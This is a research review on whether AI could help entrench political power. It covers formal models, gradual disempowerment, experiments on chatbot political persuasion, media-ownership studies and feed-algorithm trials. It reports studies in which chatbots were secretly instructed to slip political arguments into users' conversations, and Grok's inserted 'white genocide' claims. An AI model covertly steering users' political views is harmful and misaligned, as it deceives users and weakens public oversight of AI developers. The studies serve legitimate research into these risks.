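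A very large bonus can have the opposite effect. If citizens would win even at their most disorganised, the elite may stop spending altogether, and democracy becomes permanent. The outcome with heavy spending may also remain possible, and which of the two occurs can depend on what people expect. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore recommend combining democratic reforms with measures that make political spending less effective or reduce what the elite gains from winning. For AI, that could mean passing an inspection law together with limits on corporate political spending.

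In Acemoglu and Robinson's main results, the elite's advantage is never permanent. Citizens always have some chance of organising well enough to win, because their random source of power has no upper limit. If it had one, they note, the elite's chance of winning could reach 100%. Acemoglu's protest model suggests how AI might impose such a limit, since a state that can identify enough protesters prevents large protests altogether.

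### An industry divided over regulation

In this model, every member of the elite wants the same policy, but AI developers disagree about regulation. Suppose that six of ten companies oppose an inspection law and four support it, and that each spends 2 units. Most of the spending cancels out, leaving the opponents with a net advantage of 4 points, far too little to offset the citizens' bonus of 20.

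The result is less reassuring when each company chooses how much to spend. An extra unit of spending changes the odds by the same amount whichever side spends it, so the companies with the most at stake keep spending after the others have stopped. If inspections would cost each opponent more than they would benefit each supporter, the supporters spend nothing and the opponents offset the citizens' bonus as before. In this version, disagreement among companies helps citizens only if the companies on their side have more at stake.

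That result depends on every unit of spending costing the same. Acemoglu and Robinson note that if the first units cost almost nothing and later ones cost more, both sides of a contest always spend. Companies that support regulation would then offset part of their opponents' effort. Rival AI super PACs, US political committees that can spend unlimited sums, already exist, which suggests that this case is more realistic. But the companies that support regulation may not be on the citizens' side, since they may want rules that burden their competitors more than themselves. If they win, the result could be regulatory capture by one part of the industry.

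### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., January 2025) describes a wider loop that requires neither a coup nor a sudden jump in AI's abilities. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make business decisions. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their psychological weaknesses. The state becomes an efficient AI-run bureaucracy with no real place for democratic participation.

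The three parts reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation can buy political influence, and governments that depend on those companies for revenue have less reason to slow automation. If AI-produced culture makes leaving decisions to machines seem normal, fewer voters object to it.

These connections matter because they can raise the loop gain above 1. Suppose that each of the three parts, on its own, turns a loss of human influence into a further loss half as large, so that an initial loss of 10 points eventually grows to 20. Now suppose that a loss in one part also causes a loss 0.3 times as large in each of the other two. If all three start with the same loss, each then suffers a further loss 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1 times as large. Each round of losses is larger than the last, although each part would have been stable alone.

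The connections could also be protective. People with savings can fund independent media and campaigns, and voters can make a government tax automation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the scenario for using feedback only to make risks worse and for showing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the numerical example, if a loss in one part instead caused a recovery 0.1 times as large in each of the others, a 10-point loss in all three would grow to about 14 points rather than 20.

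Jedlička expects much of the opposition to come early, because people respond to what they believe a technology will do, just as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. Those beliefs can lead people to form coalitions and make political demands before the expected harm arrives. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a recovery. A conflict over AI could also bring to power a government that suspends elections, and Jedlička includes lock-in among the likely social mechanisms.

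British history gives some support to both views. Tax officials still collect revenue in the name of a monarch who has almost no say in how the government spends it, so formal authority can long outlast real influence. But people with power usually notice when they are losing it, and resist. Charles I was executed and James II deposed before the monarchy accepted its modern role.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises other objections. Its rough guess is that these scenarios are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, could be good because such systems could be less selfish and more competent than human officials. Finally, it suggests that people could deal with the problems as they emerge, since a slow loss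 of influence leaves time to respond, whereas the signs of an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup may come too late.

One of the paper's authors said in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI to represent them, these representatives might not solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. In the author's example, local governments in an arms race all have highly capable AI diplomats, which might negotiate an end to it or rush to commit to threats before their rivals do. The author was unsure which would happen, and thought it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

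The same question applies to AI regulation, since several countries might all prefer strict rules but avoid them for fear of falling behind. Seeing the problem early would not be enough, because each government would be responding sensibly to the others. Dealing with problems as they emerge also depends on institutions still being able to act, which is more plausible when the loop gain is low and the decline is slow.

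### When an advantage fails to last

Rivals can stop an advantage from becoming permanent if they remain strong enough to challenge the leader. But a rival can also give the leader a reason to entrench itself. In Kunievsky's model, competition can lead an elite to unite the public behind its own policy to lock out future competitors.

Rivals may also fall too far behind to catch up. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, especially to automate AI research. The company with the best system would then improve fastest, which could create a "winner takes all" dynamic. It might also release less to the public to protect its lead, so outsiders could miss how much power it was gathering. The argument is based on incentives, and it fails if competitors automate their research about as quickly.

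A merger between leading AI developers would weaken several checks on entrenchment. The merged company would have fewer rivals, a government would have to pay fewer companies to keep their assistants silent, and there would be fewer companies that might disagree with the rest of the industry about regulation. Competition policy could therefore do more to prevent entrenchment than any one of these models implies.

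Regular elections help prevent a political advantage from becoming permanent because the advantage has to survive each of them. Suppose that opponents of AI rules have an 80% chance of keeping control of the legislature at every election. They would win ten in a row only about 11% of the time, and they would need a 93% chance at each election to have an even chance of winning all ten. But elections protect against a permanent advantage only if voters can learn what the winners have done, as Besley and Prat's model shows.

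The calculation also assumes that winning one election doesn't help with the next. If the loop worked, every victory would weaken the rules further and add to the winners' influence. Suppose their chance of winning was 80% in the first election, then 85%, 90% and 95% in the next three, and 99% in each one after that. They would win ten elections in a row about 55% of the time. Nearly all the risk would come in the first four elections, because a group that won those would win the remaining six about 94% of the time.

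## Experiments on political persuasion by chatbots

Kunievsky's model describes how an elite might behave if AI made public opinion cheaper to change. Randomised experiments can test whether AI does this. Most of them have people discuss politics with a chatbot and measure how far their views shift. The effect on a whole electorate also depends on how many people have such conversations, and a 2026 field experiment measured both.

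### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers instructed 19 AI models to persuade participants, across 707 issues. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, agreement moved by an average of 9.4 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

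The most effective technique was telling the model to fill the conversation with facts. Models given that instruction moved people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added about 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages did not clearly beat a generic one, and it found no clear benefit from interaction. In the larger UK experiments, however, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

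Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people, and had it pick the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. A political campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help from a leading AI developer, so developers have less of a monopoly on this means of influence than step 1 might suggest.

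Settings that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. Across all conversations, 81% of the claims that the researchers checked were accurate, but telling a later version of GPT-4o to supply information lowered its share from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5, while getting 30% of its claims wrong. The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive, since a model told to make up facts was no more persuasive. More probably, models make more mistakes when they produce a lot of claims.

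People's views of presidential candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots argued for a candidate in a national election. The 2,306 participants in the US experiment knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Polskie Radio reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. These effects are about four times as large as those of video advertisements in earlier elections, and roughly a third of the effect remained after a month.

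The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland, where opponents of a candidate moved by up to 10 points in samples that Scientific American puts at about 1,500 and 2,100 people. About one participant in ten there switched their stated vote, co-author David Rand says in The Star's *Studies* (2025). The shift also reached double digits in a test with some 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. AI rules probably resemble that measure more than a presidential race, because few voters have firm views on them.

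### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Campaigns already employ people to persuade, so a chatbot gives its owner an advantage only if it is better or cheaper. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people, without telling them whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

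| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with a control conversation (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of a survey panel | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 debaters and panel members had an individual estimated effect above the AI's average.

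The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and it did no better than the coached debaters. Whether people felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

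Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A chatbot that sways voters in spring will therefore have little influence on a November election unless it keeps persuading them. But a brief change of opinion at election time can have lasting consequences, because the winners serve a full term.

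Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had access to the same chatbots, developers would still decide which positions their models argue for, so a developer could favour one side. Freely downloadable models limit this power, because a campaign that a developer turns away can train its own chatbot.

### From opinions to actions

Legislators and agencies respond to people who vote, write to them or sign petitions, but people who change their opinions don't always act on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. They counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. A persuasive conversation of about seven minutes with a chatbot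 raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying information worked well for changing opinions, but it was the weakest of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. The two effects were not significantly correlated across the 15 versions in one experiment and the eight in the other, but with so few versions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation.

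The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but gained signatures mainly from people who already supported it. Someone who wanted to influence a legislature could therefore mobilise people who already agree, without changing public opinion. This would distort what officials hear only if one side did it much more than the other. Signing a petition is easy, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to more demanding actions.

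### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it slips in political arguments. They built a platform resembling ChatGPT, with web search, voice and image features. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants used the chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began, so that they would become familiar with it.

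The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everybody. The instructions were to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, and at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

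The researchers chose UBI to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. An AI company might also want to promote it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

The main outcome combined answers to three questions about UBI. The researchers reported effects on it in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much survey answers vary. They also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot measure.

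| | Covert arguments over eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change in the hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming UBI | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The covert effect on attitudes only just passed the preregistered statistical test. The result on the hypothetical vote was compatible with anything from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain, so it can't be distinguished from zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect and no sign that one was building.

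### Exposure multiplied by effect

Many people in the covert group never saw the chatbot mention UBI. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. This brought the share to 60%. The chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

Not every mention was an argument for the intended side. Among people who completed the final survey, the instructions raised the share who met at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions had no effect on anyone else, the effect across the whole group is

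share reached × effect on each person reached = 0.51 × 0.068 SD ≈ 0.034 SD

Low exposure explains part of the gap between covert and overt persuasion, but the weakness of the covert arguments explains more. If the covert arguments had moved the 51% of the group they reached by 0.36 SD, as the overt conversation did, the effect across the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 SD, about five times what Velez and colleagues found. If the covert arguments had reached everyone but been no more persuasive, the effect would have been 0.068 SD, about twice what they found.

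The covert effect was weak partly because a sentence or two about UBI in the middle of a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Timing also contributed, because the researchers measured the overt effect right after the conversation, while days or weeks could pass between a covert argument and the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before that survey, the covert effect on those reached was about 0.14 SD. These people were not a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

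A fairer comparison would measure the overt effect again after a month. The researchers had planned a later survey but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. If the overt effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 experiments, about 0.14 SD would remain. That is only twice the covert effect on the people it reached, so part of the tenfold gap may come from measuring the overt effect sooner after exposure than the covert one.

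Greater exposure to persuasive arguments did not clearly increase the chatbot's effect on participants' views. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many opportunities each person would give the chatbot to make such arguments. The third with the most predicted opportunities saw more than twice as many persuasive arguments as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. This counts against the idea that small nudges steadily add up, although even the top third saw fewer than two persuasive arguments on average.

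### Whether users would notice

Users noticed some of the covert persuasion. The covert group rated their chatbot 0.12 SD more biased than users of the unmodified chatbot rated theirs, and were 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Both differences are small, and the second is only in stated intentions. The two groups trusted the platform about equally and sent about as many messages, though the researchers were paying everyone to keep using it.

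A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice and might like the product less. Velez and colleagues took messages that had received covert replies, generated overt replies to the same messages, and scored both with a model that predicts what users prefer. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of pairs. Raising politics in unrelated conversations, as xAI's chatbot Grok did with South African politics in May 2025, is even riskier.

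*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. The prospect of losing users or credibility would do more to deter a company from biasing its chatbot if it had close competitors than if its customers had no alternative.

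Covert persuasion also has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Even without an inspection law, outsiders such as journalists and researchers could send it the same questions every week and check whether the answers become more political. The slant would be harder to catch if it appeared only in answers to certain users, for example because the chatbot used information it has stored about them.

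### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Chatbots have their best opportunity to persuade when users raise politics themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter who asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how to stop a Republican from advancing in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than a city council member. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) describes other voters using chatbots to research their ballots.

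Such requests make up a tiny share of conversations. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A broader category that included public policy and social issues made up 5.75%. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms.

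Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also puts politics at about half a percent of US conversations, close to the share for home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May.

Demand for political information rises before a general election. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity rose from under 0.5% of Claude's use to just over 1% in the weeks before the 2024 vote. Anthropic found that users asked for explanation or analysis in about two-thirds of that year's election conversations. Political conversations made up no larger a share of use in September 2026 than in 2024, though the two figures cover different products. Any growth in their number may therefore mostly reflect greater use of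 chatbots overall. These figures are all for Claude, whose users may differ from ChatGPT's.

A small share of conversations can still involve a fair number of people. If users ask for a voting recommendation in 0.01% of conversations, at most 0.8% of those who have ten conversations a week would ask for one over eight weeks, or 80 conversations. If a slanted answer changed one vote in ten, as the overt chatbots did in Canada and Poland, it would change at most 0.08% of these users' votes. People who ask for a recommendation may be more willing to follow it, but even if all of them did, no more than 0.8% of these users' votes would change. Users mostly ask for explanations, so slanted explanations would reach more people, but probably with a weaker effect on each.

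### What a company could still achieve

An effect of 1 percentage point could decide a close election. Suppose 40% of voters use a chatbot whose owner secretly favours one party, and half of them support the other party. If the chatbot persuades 1% of that half to switch, it moves 0.2% of all votes and changes the margin between the parties by 0.4 points. An effect of 3.7%, the top of the experiment's range, would change the margin by about 1.5 points. Races that close are rare, but a few seats can decide whether a law passes.

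Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election or on a more polarised issue, where people have firmer views. Their platform's economics stories and suggested topics also created more openings than ordinary use would. Without them, reaching the same share of people would have taken another 11 weeks. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited enrolled. Those who did were more politically engaged than other voters, and about half were Democrats.

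The experiment may also underestimate what a company could do in other ways. The researchers only gave the chatbot instructions and did not train it to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, such training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. If it helped as much here, the covert effect would rise from 0.034 to about 0.05 SD, but training alone would not create more openings. A company could also steer users towards biased sources, which the experiment did not test. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month before the covert arguments began, whereas a commercial assistant may have years of a user's history and trust.

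### Persuasion about AI rules

The main results of these experiments concern candidates, petitions, universal basic income and broad sets of policy issues. None of them isolates opinion on AI regulation, so they don't show how much a chatbot could weaken public support for regulating its own developer.

The closest test is a pilot that Velez and colleagues ran before their main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It argued to a random half that social media is good for mental health and gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10 SD, and after nine weeks it was no longer detectable.

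One survey question was whether the government should ban children under 16 from social media. Support for a ban fell by 0.045 SD, which was not distinguishable from zero, and there was no detectable change in any later survey. But participants' belief that scientists agree social media is harmful clearly fell, by 0.19 SD. The chatbot was told to argue about mental health, not about a ban, so arguing directly against the ban might have had a larger effect. Still, playing down a technology's harms did not detectably reduce support for regulating it, and step 3 of the loop would need a reduction of that kind.

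The UBI results also suggest that opposing a policy covertly may be harder than promoting one. Participants whose chatbot argued for UBI had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those whose chatbot argued against it. The effect on attitudes was 0.057 SD in the pro-UBI group and 0.022 SD in the anti-UBI group. Arguments against UBI were harder to introduce naturally, and the chatbot often acknowledged the policy's benefits before criticising it. A company using a chatbot to fight an inspection law might have the same difficulty, unless the chatbot promoted an alternative such as voluntary standards.

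## Studies of who controls news and social media feeds

People come to a news channel or social media feed to see whatever it shows them, so its owner can raise politics more easily than a chatbot, which can seldom do so unless its users do first. Ownership could give someone the power to change how people vote, choose which issues get attention, and make politicians afraid of hostile coverage. Most of the research is about television and newspapers, so it tests what control of information can do, whether or not AI is involved.

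### Slanted news and votes

Viewers choose channels they already agree with, so comparing people who watch a slanted channel with people who don't reveals little about its influence. Researchers therefore use natural experiments, in which an outlet arrived, changed hands or gained an advantage for reasons unrelated to local opinion, and check whether opinion or voting then changed.

In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used differences in channel order between US cable systems. People watch a channel more when it is number 25 than when it is number 65. After Fox News launched in 1996, its number in each area depended largely on when the local cable company upgraded its equipment and which other new channels the company was adding. Areas where Fox News got a low number had not been more Republican beforehand. If cable companies had given Fox News low numbers where it was already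 popular, satellite subscribers in those areas would also have watched it more, but they did not, and they all had the same national line-up.

A typical difference in channel position added about 2.5 minutes of viewing a week, which raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points among the viewers it affected. Microeconomic Insights' *Bias in cable news* reports that in 2008, John McCain's vote share was 0.27 points higher for every ten places nearer the start of the line-up. MSNBC, a rival channel, had no clear effect.

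Martin and Yurukoglu then used a model to estimate that, without Fox News on cable, the Republican vote share would have been 0.5 points lower in 2000, 3.6 points lower in 2004 and 6.3 points lower in 2008. The effect grew because the audience roughly doubled and the channel moved to the right. The later figures are much less certain than the 0.3-point estimate, because the natural experiment compares people whose viewing differed by a few minutes, while average viewing in the model is about an hour a week.

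In the same model, a single owner of Fox News, MSNBC and CNN could have moved the 2008 vote by up to 29 points, compared with 19 for an owner of CNN alone. Each figure is the gap between the best result the owner could get for one party and the best it could get for the other. The model assumes an owner who cares only about votes, whereas real channels also have to make money.

Some owners do give up audience or money, however. According to the model, Fox News was well to the right of the position that would have attracted the most viewers. The American billionaire Sheldon Adelson launched Israel Hayom, a free Israeli newspaper, in 2007 with the encouragement of Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition. It lost about $27 million a year, but within four years it was the country's most widely read newspaper. In *Media Ownership as a Political Investment*, published in The Journal of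 Politics, Grossman, Margalit and Mitts estimate that right-wing parties' vote share was 2.1 percentage points higher where readership was high than where it was low. Turnout did not change, so the newspaper probably won voters over rather than mobilising existing supporters. But the newspaper's spread was not random, so this estimate depends more on statistical adjustments than the one for cable channels.

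### Choosing what gets covered

Israel Hayom also differed from its main rival in the subjects it chose to report. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) directly studied owners' power over which subjects are reported, using 216 purchases of local television stations by the three largest US owners. It compared how each station's news changed after the purchase with changes at other stations, including rivals in the same market.

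After Sinclair bought a station, coverage of local events and local politicians fell by about 10%. Sinclair has a reputation for conservative politics and requires its stations to broadcast segments it produces centrally. Local coverage rose by a similar amount after Nexstar bought a station, and purchases by Gray had no clear effect. All three are large chains, so the difference seems to come from the particular owner rather than its size.

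Ratings did not detectably fall at the stations Sinclair bought, and the researchers could rule out a drop of more than about 3%. Audiences may therefore do little to restrain an owner who changes the news. Velez and colleagues found that users liked a covertly political chatbot slightly less, but the television evidence suggests that this may not be enough to make many people stop using it.

The purchases also had no detectable effect on whether people knew who represented them in Congress. Martin and colleagues attribute this partly to US rules that generally stop one company from owning more than one of the four leading stations in a market, so most viewers were watching a station that had not changed hands. The result fits the media capture model, in which independent outlets make it harder to keep voters uninformed. However, other research that Martin and colleagues cite links Sinclair's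 purchases to changes in presidential vote shares and in police behaviour.

### Making politicians afraid

A media owner might influence a legislature without changing any election results. Clinton and Enamorado (2014) tested this in *The National News Media's Effect on Congress* using the gradual spread of Fox News, which had reached nearly 20% of US towns by the end of 2000. They compared House members whose districts received the channel with similar members whose districts did not.

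Members of Congress became slightly more likely to oppose President Bill Clinton about two years after Fox News became available in their districts. The channel did not affect who won re-election, and newly elected members from districts with Fox News were no more conservative than other newcomers. The most likely explanation is that sitting members moved to the right because they expected their voters to do the same.

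*The Influence of News Media on Political Elites* found that Fox News moved both Democrats and Republicans in Congress towards the Republican position on divisive votes, but only in the last months before an election. The researchers could not establish exactly how this happened, but in LSE's *Fox News pushes Democrats and Republicans to be more conservative* (2015), they write that voters appear to be the link, perhaps because some viewers contacted their representatives to argue for conservative positions.

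These two studies are closer to step 3 of the loop than the research on voters is, because they show a news channel changing what legislators do. But the effect was small and seems to depend on voters paying attention, and AI bills rarely decide elections. Even if voters ignore a legislator's vote on AI, an owner could punish it with hostile coverage of something else, such as crime. Neither study tests such retaliation, or whether a private threat of it would work.

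### Experiments on social media feeds

Social media companies use algorithms to decide which posts each person sees. Researchers can randomly assign people to different feeds, so they don't need to find a natural experiment.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, during the 2020 election to reduce how much people saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed participants' feeds on three platforms without the companies' help, using a browser extension that participants installed.

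| Platform and year | What changed | Participants | Duration | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, 2023 | Chronological users switched to the algorithm | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Views on policy and current events moved 0.12 SD to the right |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm users switched to the chronological feed | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | About a third less content from like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected on eight measures |
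| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–2025 | Five alternative ways of ranking posts | 9,386 | 6 months | Hostility between parties fell by 0.03 SD |

On X, people who switched to the algorithmic feed gave more priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and their hostility towards the other party did not change.

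The algorithm showed people more posts from conservatives and political activists, and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those activists' posts can keep appearing after the algorithm is switched off, because a chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows. This may be why switching the algorithm off had no effect.

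The raw figures fit that explanation. After seven weeks, 41% of the people who had switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had used the algorithm before the experiment, the share was about 40% whether they stayed on it or switched to the chronological feed. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, so the two groups may have reacted differently for that reason.

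If an algorithm mainly affects people when they first start using it, the Facebook result is less reassuring, because the experiments removed some content or the ranking algorithm for people who had already used Meta's platforms, often for years. Nyhan and colleagues reduced the share of content from like-minded sources from 54% to 36% and found no effect on polarisation. They could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, but not smaller ones. Other experiments in the same project removed reshared posts or political advertisements, or restored a chronological feed, and also found no effect on polarisation. Meta had no right to block publication, so these null results are unlikely to reflect selective reporting.

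None of these experiments made a feed favour one party and measured the effect on votes, which would be the most direct test of an owner's power. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, partly to limit ethical concerns, and deliberately favouring a candidate would raise much greater ones. Gauthier and colleagues mention a related result from 2020, when people who stopped using Facebook reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

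The X experiment shows that a feed can change political opinions during ordinary use, and by more than the 0.034 SD that Velez and colleagues found for a covertly persuasive chatbot, though this comparison is rough because the two studies covered different issues and kinds of exposure. The experiment is not evidence that X's owner, Elon Musk, slanted the feed. Earlier research found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, before Musk bought the company, already favoured right-wing content. An algorithm that selects posts for engagement could have this effect under any owner.

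Language models have made it easier to slant a feed deliberately. In several versions of the experiment by Stray and colleagues, AI systems judged the content of posts almost as soon as people opened their feeds. One version replaced political posts with others that an AI model rated as likely to be valuable to both Republicans and Democrats. Across the five versions, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, which is about as much as the gap widens in the United States in two and a half years, on average.

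The researchers wanted to reduce hostility, but a platform's owner could use the same method to favour a party or hide criticism of AI companies. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, so changing what people see does not always reduce the time they spend on a platform.

### AI developers that own the channels

Several leading AI developers already control major channels of information. Musk controls both X and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and bought X in March 2025. Google develops the Gemini models and owns YouTube and the most widely used search engine. Meta develops AI models and owns Facebook and Instagram. About a quarter of US adults get their news mainly from social media, and half get at least some of it there, according to survey figures that Gauthier and colleagues cite.

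Oracle, which rents computing power to AI developers, has gained a role in TikTok. Consortium News' *The Richest Men in the World Are Media Moguls* (2025) describes a plan, approved by President Trump in September 2025, for a group led by Oracle to buy the app's US business. Oracle would oversee security and operations, which might not include deciding what the feed recommends. Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison is the father of David Ellison, who runs Paramount, the owner of CBS News. Consortium News accuses David Ellison of making CBS News favourable to Trump, but this is a hostile commentator's judgment. Showing how far coverage has changed would require a comparison like the one for Sinclair.

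Chatbots are another channel for news because they can search the web and summarise what they find. Their owners can influence what users discuss as well as how the chatbot answers, as Velez and colleagues did with news stories and suggested topics. Developers may also give a chatbot a political leaning unintentionally. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that the safety filters and training methods that make a model helpful also affect which viewpoints it expresses.

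In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The episode showed that a single change can affect conversations across a whole platform, and that people notice steering this crude. The public accounts do not establish whether the claims changed anyone's mind.

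Omissions are harder to notice. A user of X could not easily have known that the algorithm showed far fewer posts from news organisations. Gauthier and colleagues found this by recording the first 100 posts that each of several hundred participants would see in both versions of the feed. Outsiders can repeat such a check only while a platform offers a second feed for comparison, and the company can change its algorithm at any time without telling them.

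### Coverage of AI regulation

No published study appears to have tested whether outlets cover AI regulation differently when their owners have large investments in AI. In research on other subjects, Gentzkow and Shapiro, as cited by Martin and Yurukoglu, found that owners' party politics had little influence on the slant of US newspapers. Owners' financial interests may matter more. Gilens and Hertzman found that newspapers covered the 1996 loosening of television ownership rules differently depending on what their owners stood to gain. An AI bill could affect an owner's profits just as directly.

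The method used to study Sinclair would also work for CBS News. Researchers could measure how often and how favourably CBS reported on AI bills before and after David Ellison took over Paramount in August 2025, and compare any change with coverage at ABC and NBC over the same period. A change at CBS alone would suggest that the new owner affected what viewers heard about AI rules. Comparing legislators' votes could test whether the change in coverage also affected Congress.

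## Evidence from AI surveillance in use

Surveillance influences people by making some actions riskier, as in Acemoglu's protest model. The most detailed evidence on whether AI surveillance suppresses protest comes from China, where police have bought facial recognition on a large scale and a government database lists the contracts.

### Protest and police purchases in China

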